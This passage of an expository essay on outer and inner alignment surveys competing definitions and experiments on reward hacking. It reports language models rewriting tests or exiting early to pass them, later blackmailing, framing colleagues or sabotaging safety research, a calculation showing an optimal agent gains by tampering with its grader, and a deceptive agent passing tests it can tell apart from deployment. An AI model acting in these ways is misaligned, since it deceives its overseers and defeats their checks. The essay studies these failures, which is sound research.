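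Under Hubinger's definition, the objective would not be at fault, since a model that perfectly matched the honest examples would never hack. For the same reason, hacking on the neutral prompt would count as imperfect optimization under Wentworth's definition. Neither diagnosis would lead a developer to examine the reasoning.

A commenter suggested selecting examples whose reasoning doesn't mention tests. Azarbal predicted that if this halved the mentions, the effect would shrink by 40 per cent in GPT-4o-mini and by 70 per cent in the other models. In Ngo's terms, that result would make this largely an outer alignment failure, even though the selection would discard correct answers. The original post reports neither this test nor one that trains on answers without reasoning, so the explanation is plausible but unproven. The experiment also covers only one kind of programming task, and the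 post says the effect is almost certainly not why leading models hack today.

### Rewarding cheats with and without permission

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) examines training that rewards cheating. MacDiarmid and colleagues trained language models by reinforcement learning on programming tasks with exploitable tests. Models that learned to hack the tests also began to misbehave in unrelated ways, such as sabotaging safety research. Researchers call this pattern *emergent misalignment*. The most reliable remedy was *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable. Models trained this way still hacked but did not develop the broader misbehaviour.

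Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced this result with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an openly available model. They used 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, which the model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by copying out the expected answers. They then averaged ten measures of misalignment. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop its employer from installing a system that would detect misaligned AI, and in another, it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. They also tried giving permission in advance by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as helpful and acceptable.

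| Training condition | Hacks earn reward | Misalignment after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits removed | No | Low |
| Exploits present, no permission | Yes | 0.25 to 0.36 |
| Exploits present, permission in the prompt | Yes | Close to models that never learned to hack |
| Exploits present, permission only in earlier documents | Yes | 0.37 to 0.55 |

The ranges, from five training runs without permission and four with the documents, don't overlap, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.008). Some of the extra misalignment was there before reinforcement learning began, mainly on the blackmail test, but the difference remains without that test (p = 0.016).

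The tests rewarded the same hacks in the last three conditions, so neither Hubinger's nor Wentworth's definition gives a reason to expect different results. The feedback-based definition accounts better for the effect of the prompt. Rewarding a hack is bad feedback when developers want a real solution, but good feedback when the prompt says that passing the tests is the only goal, because a hack is then what they asked for. Inoculation prompting can be seen as repairing outer alignment by changing the request to fit the reward.

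The documents are harder to explain this way. After reading them, the model described hacking favourably, even under hostile questioning, and approved of its own hacks. If permission makes feedback good, we might expect these models to be at least as safe as those without permission, but they were more misaligned. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened an association between hacking and misconduct that the model had already learned. In a separate experiment, they used documents to link hacking with a style of ethical reasoning that the model didn't already associate with it, and reinforcement learning then brought out that style.

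The experiment also makes Ngo's question about the main cause hard to answer. Removing the exploits prevents the misalignment by changing which outputs earn a reward, but adding permission to the prompt also prevents it, without changing the rewards. The cause could therefore be either the rewards or the way the model generalized from them, and the results fit both explanations equally well.

Inoculated models may even stop hacking after training. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models could cheat on arithmetic problems by rewriting the test file. They did so nearly 100 per cent of the time when the prompt contained the inoculating sentence, and almost never after the researchers removed it. But Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models which passed standard checks could still show emergent misalignment when a new prompt resembled the inoculation prompt, even if it had the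 opposite meaning. This was less common, but still happened, when the model had generated its own training examples or when the examples included reasoning. Whether such a model has generalized well depends on which prompts it receives in deployment.

Other groups have had trouble reproducing the original misalignment. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained several Olmo and GPT-OSS models at the UK AI Security Institute. Most learned to hack, but they did not consistently develop broader misalignment. Two runs of the same 7-billion-parameter Olmo model differed only in their random seed, yet the model framed its colleague 65 per cent of the time in one and 39 per cent in the other. Misalignment was so rare overall, and the error bars so wide, that Golechha and colleagues could conclude little about inoculation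 prompting.

Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found almost no broader misalignment in models that learned to reward hack. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on a varied set of exploitable programming tasks, without documents that described the hacks. Both learned to hack, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" first. They also tried the reverse of inoculation, using a prompt that strictly forbade hacking while the tests still rewarded it. The hacking rate dipped but soon recovered, and scores on the misalignment tests barely changed. Both models do become broadly misaligned when developers fine-tune them directly on examples of bad behaviour.

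Bad feedback therefore doesn't determine how far a model's bad behaviour will spread. The hacking in all these studies fits the feedback-based definition well, because the tests rewarded hacks and the models learned to hack. The definition is much less informative about blackmail and sabotage, which nobody rewarded and which varied in frequency with the model, the prompt and even the random seed.

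### A loss that matches a doctor's priorities

An objective can also match people's priorities exactly and still train a worse model. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, studied image classifiers, including one that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. Suppose doctors consider a missed case 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The natural step is to build this into the loss, by giving each class *y* a weight $w_y$:

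$$\ell^w(p, y) = -w_y \log p_y.$$

If the true probability of class *y* is $q_y$, the prediction with the lowest expected loss is

$$p^w_y = \frac{w_y q_y}{\sum_k w_k q_k}.$$

With weights of 99 and 1, the best prediction is 96 per cent for a scan with a 20 per cent chance of pneumonia, and 99.7 per cent for a scan with an 80 per cent chance. A doctor with these priorities would follow up both patients, so the weighting leads to the right decisions. But it also rewards the model little for learning to tell the two scans apart. Suppose the two kinds of scan are equally common and the model at first treats both as having a 50 per cent chance of pneumonia. When it learns to tell them apart, the ordinary loss falls by 0.193, while the weighted loss, with the weights scaled to average 1, falls by only 0.008.

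Autor and colleagues compared this weighted training with training the same network on the ordinary loss and then converting its predictions with the formula above. Over five runs, the average weighted loss for pneumonia was 0.805 with weighted training and 0.749 with the alternative. The network trained without the doctors' priorities therefore did better by the doctors' measure, and it did so in every run. It also did better on average for three other chest conditions and two sets of everyday images. The effect on the final classifications was smaller. For pneumonia, the measure of their usefulness rose from 0.292 to 0.309, and for two of the other chest conditions it didn't change.

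The images and labels were the same in both cases, so bad labels can't explain the difference. Hubinger's definition doesn't explain it either. A model that knew the true probabilities would be equally good with either loss, as long as someone converted its predictions. Without the conversion, a model that was optimal under the ordinary loss would predict 30 per cent for a scan with a 30 per cent chance of pneumonia, and anyone who took the more likely class would send the patient home. The weighted loss is therefore the better objective when judged on its own at the optimum, even though it trained the worse model.

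The result is also evidence against a claim Byrnes made in support of his definition. He said that if a reward already matches the behaviour designers want, replacing it with another reward for external behaviour would seem only to make things worse. In these experiments, replacing the loss improved the results. The counterexample is indirect, because Byrnes was writing about agents with goals and a pneumonia classifier has none. But it shows that a network that learns imperfectly can do better with an objective that differs from what people want, as long as someone corrects for the difference afterwards.

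## What outer alignment must be combined with, and whether the split is useful

In *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, Hubinger diagrams what a safe model needs besides a good objective. He chose his definitions so that solving the problems lower in the diagram would solve the ones above them. One way to judge a definition of outer alignment is therefore to check whether solving the lower problems would solve the higher ones under that definition.

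### Hubinger's chain of implications

At the top of the diagram is *impact alignment*. An agent is impact aligned if it takes no actions that people would judge bad, dangerous or catastrophic. Several of the other terms rely on the agent's *behavioural objective*, the goal that a perfect observer would infer from what it does. An agent has *objective robustness* if the best policy for that inferred goal does nothing bad by the standard of the training objective. It has *capability robustness* if it pursues the inferred goal well even on inputs unlike those in training. Intent alignment, as before, means that the best policy for the inferred goal does nothing that people would judge bad. The diagram then claims that

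$$\text{outer alignment} \;\wedge\; \text{objective robustness} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{intent alignment},$$

$$\text{intent alignment} \;\wedge\; \text{capability robustness} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{impact alignment}.$$

Suppose a robot earns its reward for clean floors, and its owners want only clean floors without damage. If every floor in training was white, the robot may have learned to make floors white. It lacks objective robustness if it then bleaches a blue carpet in a new house. A robot that does aim for clean floors, but falls down an unfamiliar staircase and injures someone, lacks capability robustness.

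Inner alignment appears in the diagram only as one way to achieve objective robustness in mesa-optimizers. Hubinger therefore concluded that impact alignment does not split into outer and inner alignment. Together they give at most intent alignment, and a model that does no internal search can be intent aligned without being inner aligned.

The definition of intent alignment took him three attempts. At first, an agent was intent aligned if its behavioural objective was "aligned with humans". A reader asked what it means for a goal, as opposed to an agent, to be aligned. A weak robot that wants to win at chess just plays good moves, but a stronger one with the same goal might drug its opponent's tea. Hubinger then tried to define the term through outer alignment. Writing *B*(*M*) for the goal inferred from model *M*, the two definitions became

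$$M \text{ is intent aligned} \iff B(M) \text{ is outer aligned},$$

$$r \text{ is outer aligned} \iff \text{every model optimal on } r \text{ is intent aligned}.$$

Another reader pointed out that the two definitions were circular. They don't determine which models are aligned, because they are consistent with calling every model aligned or, provided that every objective has an optimal model, with calling none aligned. The final version removes the circularity by referring instead to whether people would judge the best policy's actions to be bad. Under this version, the chess goal fails if the best policy for winning includes the tea.

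Even after this repair, the implications do not strictly hold. Objective robustness requires only that the best policy for the inferred goal do nothing *bad* by the training objective, but outer alignment covers only models that are *optimal* on that objective. A policy that scores 0.99 out of 1 may do nothing bad by the objective's standard and still be a disaster, like policy B in the earlier table. The first implication therefore needs a stronger form of objective robustness, in which the best policy for the inferred goal also gets the best possible score on the training objective.

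The second implication has a similar gap. One reviewer imagined an AI researcher who is unwittingly building a dangerous, unaligned AI. The researcher is intent aligned, because the best policy for the researcher's goal would avoid the mistake, but the consequences are catastrophic. For the implication to hold, the researcher must lack capability robustness, and the reviewer couldn't see in what sense that was true. The researcher may be excellent at nearly everything else. The implication would hold if "performs well" meant "never makes a catastrophic mistake", but then capability robustness would include most of the safety problem.

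The reviewer complained more broadly that the key terms, including perfect inference of a goal, lack formal definitions. No one has specified how well an agent must perform on unfamiliar inputs, either. The "no free lunch" theorems imply that no learner can do well on unfamiliar inputs unless the possible inputs are restricted in some way, and the definition gives no restriction. The reviewer wanted mathematical notation and at least one very simple model in which all the terms are precise.

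### Separating goals from competence

Jack Koch and Lauro Langosco, who worked on the CoinRun experiments, argued in 2021 that the diagram's distinction between goals and competence may be empty. Hubinger infers goals by *inverse reinforcement learning*, which works backwards from an agent's behaviour to a reward function that would explain it. If the method assumes that the agent acts optimally, then for any deterministic policy π it can return

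$$R_\pi(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(s),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Every such policy is optimal for its own $R_\pi$, so no agent can lack capability robustness. The robot that fell down the stairs would count as having the goal of falling down them. If the method instead allows for mistakes, someone has to decide which actions are mistakes and which reveal a strange preference. An observer who knows what the agent would do in every situation already knows whether it is safe, without inferring a goal.

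Koch and Langosco contrasted this scheme with the one that Shah preferred, which they called generalization-focused. In that scheme, outer alignment depends only on the behaviour the objective encourages in training, and acceptable behaviour everywhere else is a matter of robustness. This is close to the feedback-based definition of outer alignment. The reward for reaching exits is outer aligned in this sense even if every exit in training is red, and the red-seeker and the deceptive agent count as failures of robustness.

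Within this scheme, Koch and Langosco still wanted to distinguish incompetent failures from competent ones, as two ends of a spectrum. A model that becomes incompetent causes accidents, but one that skilfully pursues the wrong thing can reach arbitrarily bad states. They thought it more natural to say that the CoinRun agent had learned to get past obstacles and was heading for the wrong place than to say that it lacked the ability to find coins.

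The drawback of Shah's scheme is that robustness includes most of the problem. He defines it as "acceptable behavior in all situations", so it covers deception, unfamiliar doors and anything else that training left out.

### Demski's two routes

Demski kept switching between two meanings of intent alignment, one based on the goal inferred from a model's behaviour and the other on its mesa-objective. In *Re-Define Intent Alignment?*, he proposed adopting the second. Inner and outer alignment would then together imply intent alignment directly, and beginners could think of them as a pair. The drawback is that this definition requires the model to have a mesa-objective. A commenter who did not expect mesa-optimizers to appear in practice wanted a notion of intent that also covers messier goals, such as those of humans.

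In a sequel in July 2021, Demski put Hubinger's and Shah's schemes into one graph. At first they seemed to need the same three things (outer alignment, objective robustness and capability robustness) and to differ only in how they grouped them. On a closer look, the terms meant different things, so he drew two routes to a well-behaved system:

| Condition on | Objective-focused route | Generalization-focused route |
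|---|---|---|
| The objective | It is good in every situation | It is good on the training data |
| The model's goal | Its mesa-objective fits the objective | The goal inferred from its behaviour generalizes acceptably |
| The model's competence | It pursues its mesa-objective well in new situations | It pursues the inferred goal well in new situations |

Combining parts from different routes doesn't always produce good behaviour. A commenter asked why the graph had no arrow from intent alignment and robustness to good behaviour. Demski replied that a model could have a human-friendly mesa-objective and be very bad at achieving it, while being very good at achieving something else. For example, a sales system might search for ways to help customers and consistently fail to find any, yet raise sales in every new market by misleading people. If its training objective is sales, the system is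 robust in Hubinger's sense and intent aligned by Demski's definition.

Demski also noticed a problem with objective robustness, which Hubinger defined as requiring the model's goal to fit the training objective even in new situations. The model can't learn from scores it never receives in training, so developers would have to convey what the objective requires in those situations through more varied data, suitable inductive biases or a separate method for shaping the model's goals.

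He eventually dropped the reference to the objective and required only that the inferred goal generalize "acceptably", which he thought better represented Shah's view. This result is weaker because a system that passes does nothing terrible but need not keep pursuing what people want. Demski considered that a reasonable aim. One commenter thought a literal guarantee for all situations was doomed, and suggested that developers retrain a system periodically so that it only has to cope with the changes since the last round.

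### How many components a subproblem involves

Wentworth objected to all of these schemes, arguing that a complete list of necessary subgoals can still be a bad way to divide the work. He judges a division by whether each subproblem involves only a few components of the system, ideally one. The components he listed were the objective, the training data or environment, the architecture, the initial parameters and the training algorithm. A good division would let several teams building an aligned AI each work on their own components without constantly undoing the others' work.

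Ideally, he wrote, outer alignment would be a property of the objective alone, and inner alignment a property of the architecture, the initial parameters and the training algorithm. Hubinger's definition nearly meets this ideal for outer alignment. A team that designs rewards can test a reward without knowing which optimizer other teams will use, although it needs to know something about the deployment environment and the class of models. But objective robustness then depends on every component, including the objective, so a team that improves the data may have to start again when the reward changes, as the two maze rewards showed.

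Wentworth's original definition instead isolates the search for a top-scoring model, because it makes outer alignment depend on the objective, the data, the architecture and the deployment environment. The team responsible for the optimizer gets a clear assignment, while everyone else shares one large problem. His definition therefore does worse than Hubinger's on the outer side of his own test and better on the inner side, but neither gives two subproblems that separate teams could solve independently.

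A reply to Wentworth defended imperfect splits with the example of *logical induction*, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical claims. While inventing it, Scott Garrabrant first built systems that each had one desirable property, then combined more and more of the properties. The finished method has no separate part for each property. By analogy, the reply argued, a system with only objective robustness would be worth building because it would show that the property is achievable, even if none of the system's parts ended up in the final design.

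This is a fair defence of the split as a source of research problems, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to solve the parts separately and then combine the solutions. For that purpose, *The Alignment Problems* favours dividing alignment into low-stakes and high-stakes problems, because solutions to both would point to a solution of the whole, whereas the inner and outer problems are too vague to combine this way.

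### Turner's case against the split

Alex Turner thinks the split has made alignment look harder than it is. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, he criticizes a plan in which developers write an objective that very closely captures what people want, train the AI on it, and get the AI to care only about optimizing it. Christiano had described a similar plan on AXRP as the setting where he most often uses the terms "outer" and "inner".

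Turner argues that the objective need not express what people want. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. The trainer doesn't value lifted paws, and a dog could maximize treats under that rule without ever standing up. The treats still work, because they change the dog step by step. Turner compares a loss function to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. In a small example from machine learning, the pneumonia classifiers learned better from a loss that ignored the doctors' priorities.

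He also argues that a good model need not pursue its training objective. If developers want diamonds, he thinks they should train an AI to care about diamonds rather than about a grader's *estimate* of its diamonds. He is 95 per cent confident that any such grader can be fooled.

If the grader is a physical device, even a penalty for tampering may not help. Suppose that tampering costs *c* points per step for the first *k* steps, after which the agent controls the output and awards itself *m* points per step. Over *T* steps, its average score is

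$$\frac{-ck + m(T-k)}{T} \;\to\; m \quad \text{as } T \to \infty.$$

With *c* = 1,000, *k* = 10 and *m* = 100, the average over 1,000 steps is 89, far above an honest score of 1. An agent that maximizes its long-run score therefore tampers if it can. This is a serious problem for Hubinger's definition, since he counts hacks as part of the objective. But the result applies only to an optimal agent, and Turner argues that developers needn't build one.

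Turner uses people as evidence that they needn't. Human brains contain reward circuitry, but people don't usually live to maximize its output. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends acts on values that past rewards helped to form, and he gets no further reward. Turner concludes that human values are failures of inner alignment, and that trying to eliminate such failures rules out the only process known to have produced human-compatible values.

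This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because any process that shaped human beings would by definition have given them human values and so passed the same test. Turner himself guesses that it amounts to about one bit of evidence against the approach, meaning that the evidence is twice as likely if the approach is wrong as if it is right. That would lower a confidence of 50 per cent in the approach to 33 per cent.

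Turner would rather ask how a given series of rewards shapes the values a network learns. He admits that nobody can answer this yet, even for a simple scheme that rewards an AI whenever it makes someone smile. A reader accepted the chisel comparison but drew the opposite conclusion. If objectives don't determine a model's goals, developers have less control over the result than they thought. That seems right for now, and Turner's argument removes one reason for pessimism but doesn't provide a method for controlling the result.

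Turner allows some exceptions. In chess, where a program can check who won, he is happy to reward winning and leave the rest to training. He also says his criticism doesn't apply equally to every definition of outer alignment. Hubinger privately gave him a more relaxed one, in which developers aim for a model that has the goal the reward describes. Suppose someone watches an agent through a window and rewards it whenever it seems to reach a gold coin. A fake display in the window could fool the observer, but under this definition that doesn't matter if training produces an agent whose goal is to reach gold coins. Turner found this version compatible with some of his own ideas. But the rewards fit "reach a metal disc" just as well as "reach a gold coin", so the goal the reward describes exists only in the designers' minds.

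### Plans instead of diagnoses

Shah reached a more moderate conclusion from his quiz. He advised against sorting arbitrary failures into inner and outer, but thought the ideas could help organize a plan. Developers would first decide what counts as good feedback. They would then build a process that gives such feedback on any situation and action, and look for new situations in which the AI would act badly, so that they could add these to training or change the architecture.

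How we define good feedback determines whether other problems count as inner or outer alignment. If good feedback must reward the right reasons, then checking the AI's thinking for deception is part of giving feedback, though most people would call it inner alignment work. This difference in labels does no harm to a plan as long as someone does the checking. Even so, Shah would avoid the words "inner" and "outer" because they mislead people in practice. He would talk about the quality of the feedback and the range of the data instead.

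Turner doubts that it is always safe to look for bad behaviour in ever more situations. Suppose an AI already cares about people, and its trainers test whether it will leave the laboratory without permission. In the test, it believes that someone outside is dying and that asking first would take too long. It leaves, and the trainers penalize it. They meant to discourage disobedience, but they may also have made it less willing to help a dying person. Though only a thought experiment, this shows that searching for bad behaviour can itself produce bad feedback.

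In 2021, Hubinger proposed training stories, which do not use the two subproblems. For the maze, the training goal might be an agent that locates the exit and plans a route to it. The training rationale is the reason to expect such an agent. It might be that exits and decoys appear in every colour, so colour doesn't distinguish them, and that planning is the simplest way to succeed in so many different mazes. A critic can attack a specific claim, for instance by showing that a simple rule such as "follow the left wall" would score just as well.

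In these terms, outer and inner alignment belong to one plan, whose training goal is a model that optimizes its objective. The old terms presuppose that this is the right way to build an aligned model, which Hubinger called "our biggest mistake." A training story can have any goal, including a model that doesn't optimize anything.

The drawback of that freedom is that a description of a model's inner workings is much harder to check than a score, and that a rationale for one architecture may not apply to the next.

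### Which verdicts carry over to new systems

The best defence of Hubinger's definition is that developers can apply it to a reward before choosing an architecture. A commenter on *Re-Define Intent Alignment?* disliked the appeal to optimal models but granted that it lets people reason without considering the training setup, data or architecture. This matters because an objective can outlast the architectures it is paired with, as with image classifiers.

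But the verdict on an objective can change while the objective stays in use. As the example with policies A, B and C showed, adding a model to the class can turn a pass into a failure, and adding another can turn it back into a pass. A new architecture, or just a larger network, may add a policy that exploits a flaw in the reward. An earlier pass is therefore reliable for new models only if it covered every model that anyone might later build, and nobody has shown this for a realistic objective.

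Failures can carry over much better. In CoastRunners, circling the lagoon scores more than finishing the course normally ever can. This depends only on the points and the course, so ordinary racing won't be the best strategy for any future agent, whatever its architecture or capability. Anyone who finds such a flaw can correct the scoring rule for every future agent without understanding how any of them learns. The correction is still valuable despite Turner's chisel argument, because an agent may well find the lagoon during training, as OpenAI's did.

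The split is therefore most useful for finding faults in rewards. It is much better for showing that an objective rewards something terrible than for showing that an objective is safe.

### Alignment as generalization across requirements

A recent proposal gives up the single objective. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, represent what people want by a large collection of specific requirements, and study whether a model that meets some of them also meets the rest. Each requirement, which they call a proxy, has a loss function ℓ, a distribution *D* of examples and a threshold τ, the highest average loss that is acceptable. Let $\mathcal{T}$ be a distribution over requirements. The aim is to find a model *h* that minimizes

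$$P_{(\ell, D, \tau) \sim \mathcal{T}}\Big[\, E_{x \sim D}[\ell(h, x)] > \tau \,\Big],$$

which is the probability that *h* fails a randomly drawn requirement.

The thresholds prevent good results in one area from hiding bad ones in another. Suppose a self-driving car must keep its loss below 0.1 both on ordinary roads and in emergencies. Model A has losses of 0.01 and 0.15, and model B has 0.09 on both. Model A has the lower average loss, 0.08 against 0.09, but its loss in emergencies is too high, so only model B meets both requirements.

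To measure how far success in training carries over, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua define a misalignment gap. Let $r_t(h)$ be the model's average loss on requirement *t*, and let $\mathcal{T}_{tr}$ be the uniform distribution over the training requirements. Then

$$R(h; \mathcal{Q}) = E_{t \sim \mathcal{Q}}\big[\max(r_t(h) - \tau_t,\, 0)^2\big], \qquad G(h) = R(h; \mathcal{T}) - R(h; \mathcal{T}_{tr}).$$

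A small gap is good only if the model also does well on the training requirements, since a model that fails everything equally has no gap.

Their main result is that, to estimate this gap for a finished model to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, an evaluator needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}\log(1/\delta)$ fresh requirements and as many fresh examples. They prove that no method can improve on this in the worst case by more than a constant factor. The result assumes that losses and thresholds lie between 0 and 1, and that the evaluator draws requirements independently from $\mathcal{T}$. It assumes nothing about the model's architecture or how it was trained, so the same procedure works for any new system.

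A simpler method, which tests every requirement with the same number of examples, needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-3}$ examples. Its chance errors look like violations. If a model's losses are fair coin flips and the threshold is one half, the model meets the requirement exactly, but a test with *k* examples gives an average squared violation of 1/(8*k*). The better method removes most of this error by combining a few large tests with many small ones, but it needs fewer examples than the simple method only at high precision. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the sample sizes in the proofs are 70,120 examples for the simple method and about 4 million for the better one.

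Developers may only want assurance that serious violations are rare, which takes much less testing. Suppose they want to detect a model that exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 on more than 5 per cent of requirements. According to the theorem, they can draw 120 requirements, test each with 35 examples and accept the model only if it passes all 120. A model that bad passes at most 5 per cent of the time. But they must settle on the model before the test. If they use the results to choose between models or to improve one, they need a new test or a different analysis.

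Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also describe a method for training on many requirements. It repeatedly trains a model on a weighted mixture of them, and after each round gives more weight to those with the largest violations. The final system picks one of the resulting models at random each time it runs. With high probability, it meets every training requirement on average over the models, though an individual model may still break one. This guarantee depends on two strong assumptions. Some single model must meet almost all requirements in $\mathcal{T}$ with a margin γ, and each round of training must come within some ξ < γ of the best achievable weighted loss. With 100 requirements, γ − ξ = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, the bound requires 6,089 rounds, which is feasible for a small classifier but not for a large language model.

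Neither theorem determines how many training requirements a learner needs before it will satisfy new ones, and the paper leaves this question open. This is the hard part of inner alignment in a new form, and the hard part of outer alignment remains in the choice of $\mathcal{T}$. The red-seeker passes every test if no requirement includes blue doors, but the evaluator will probably catch it if some do and $\mathcal{T}$ gives them enough weight. A deceptive agent that can tell a test from deployment could still pass all 120 requirements, because the guarantee covers only the test examples, not what the agent does afterwards.
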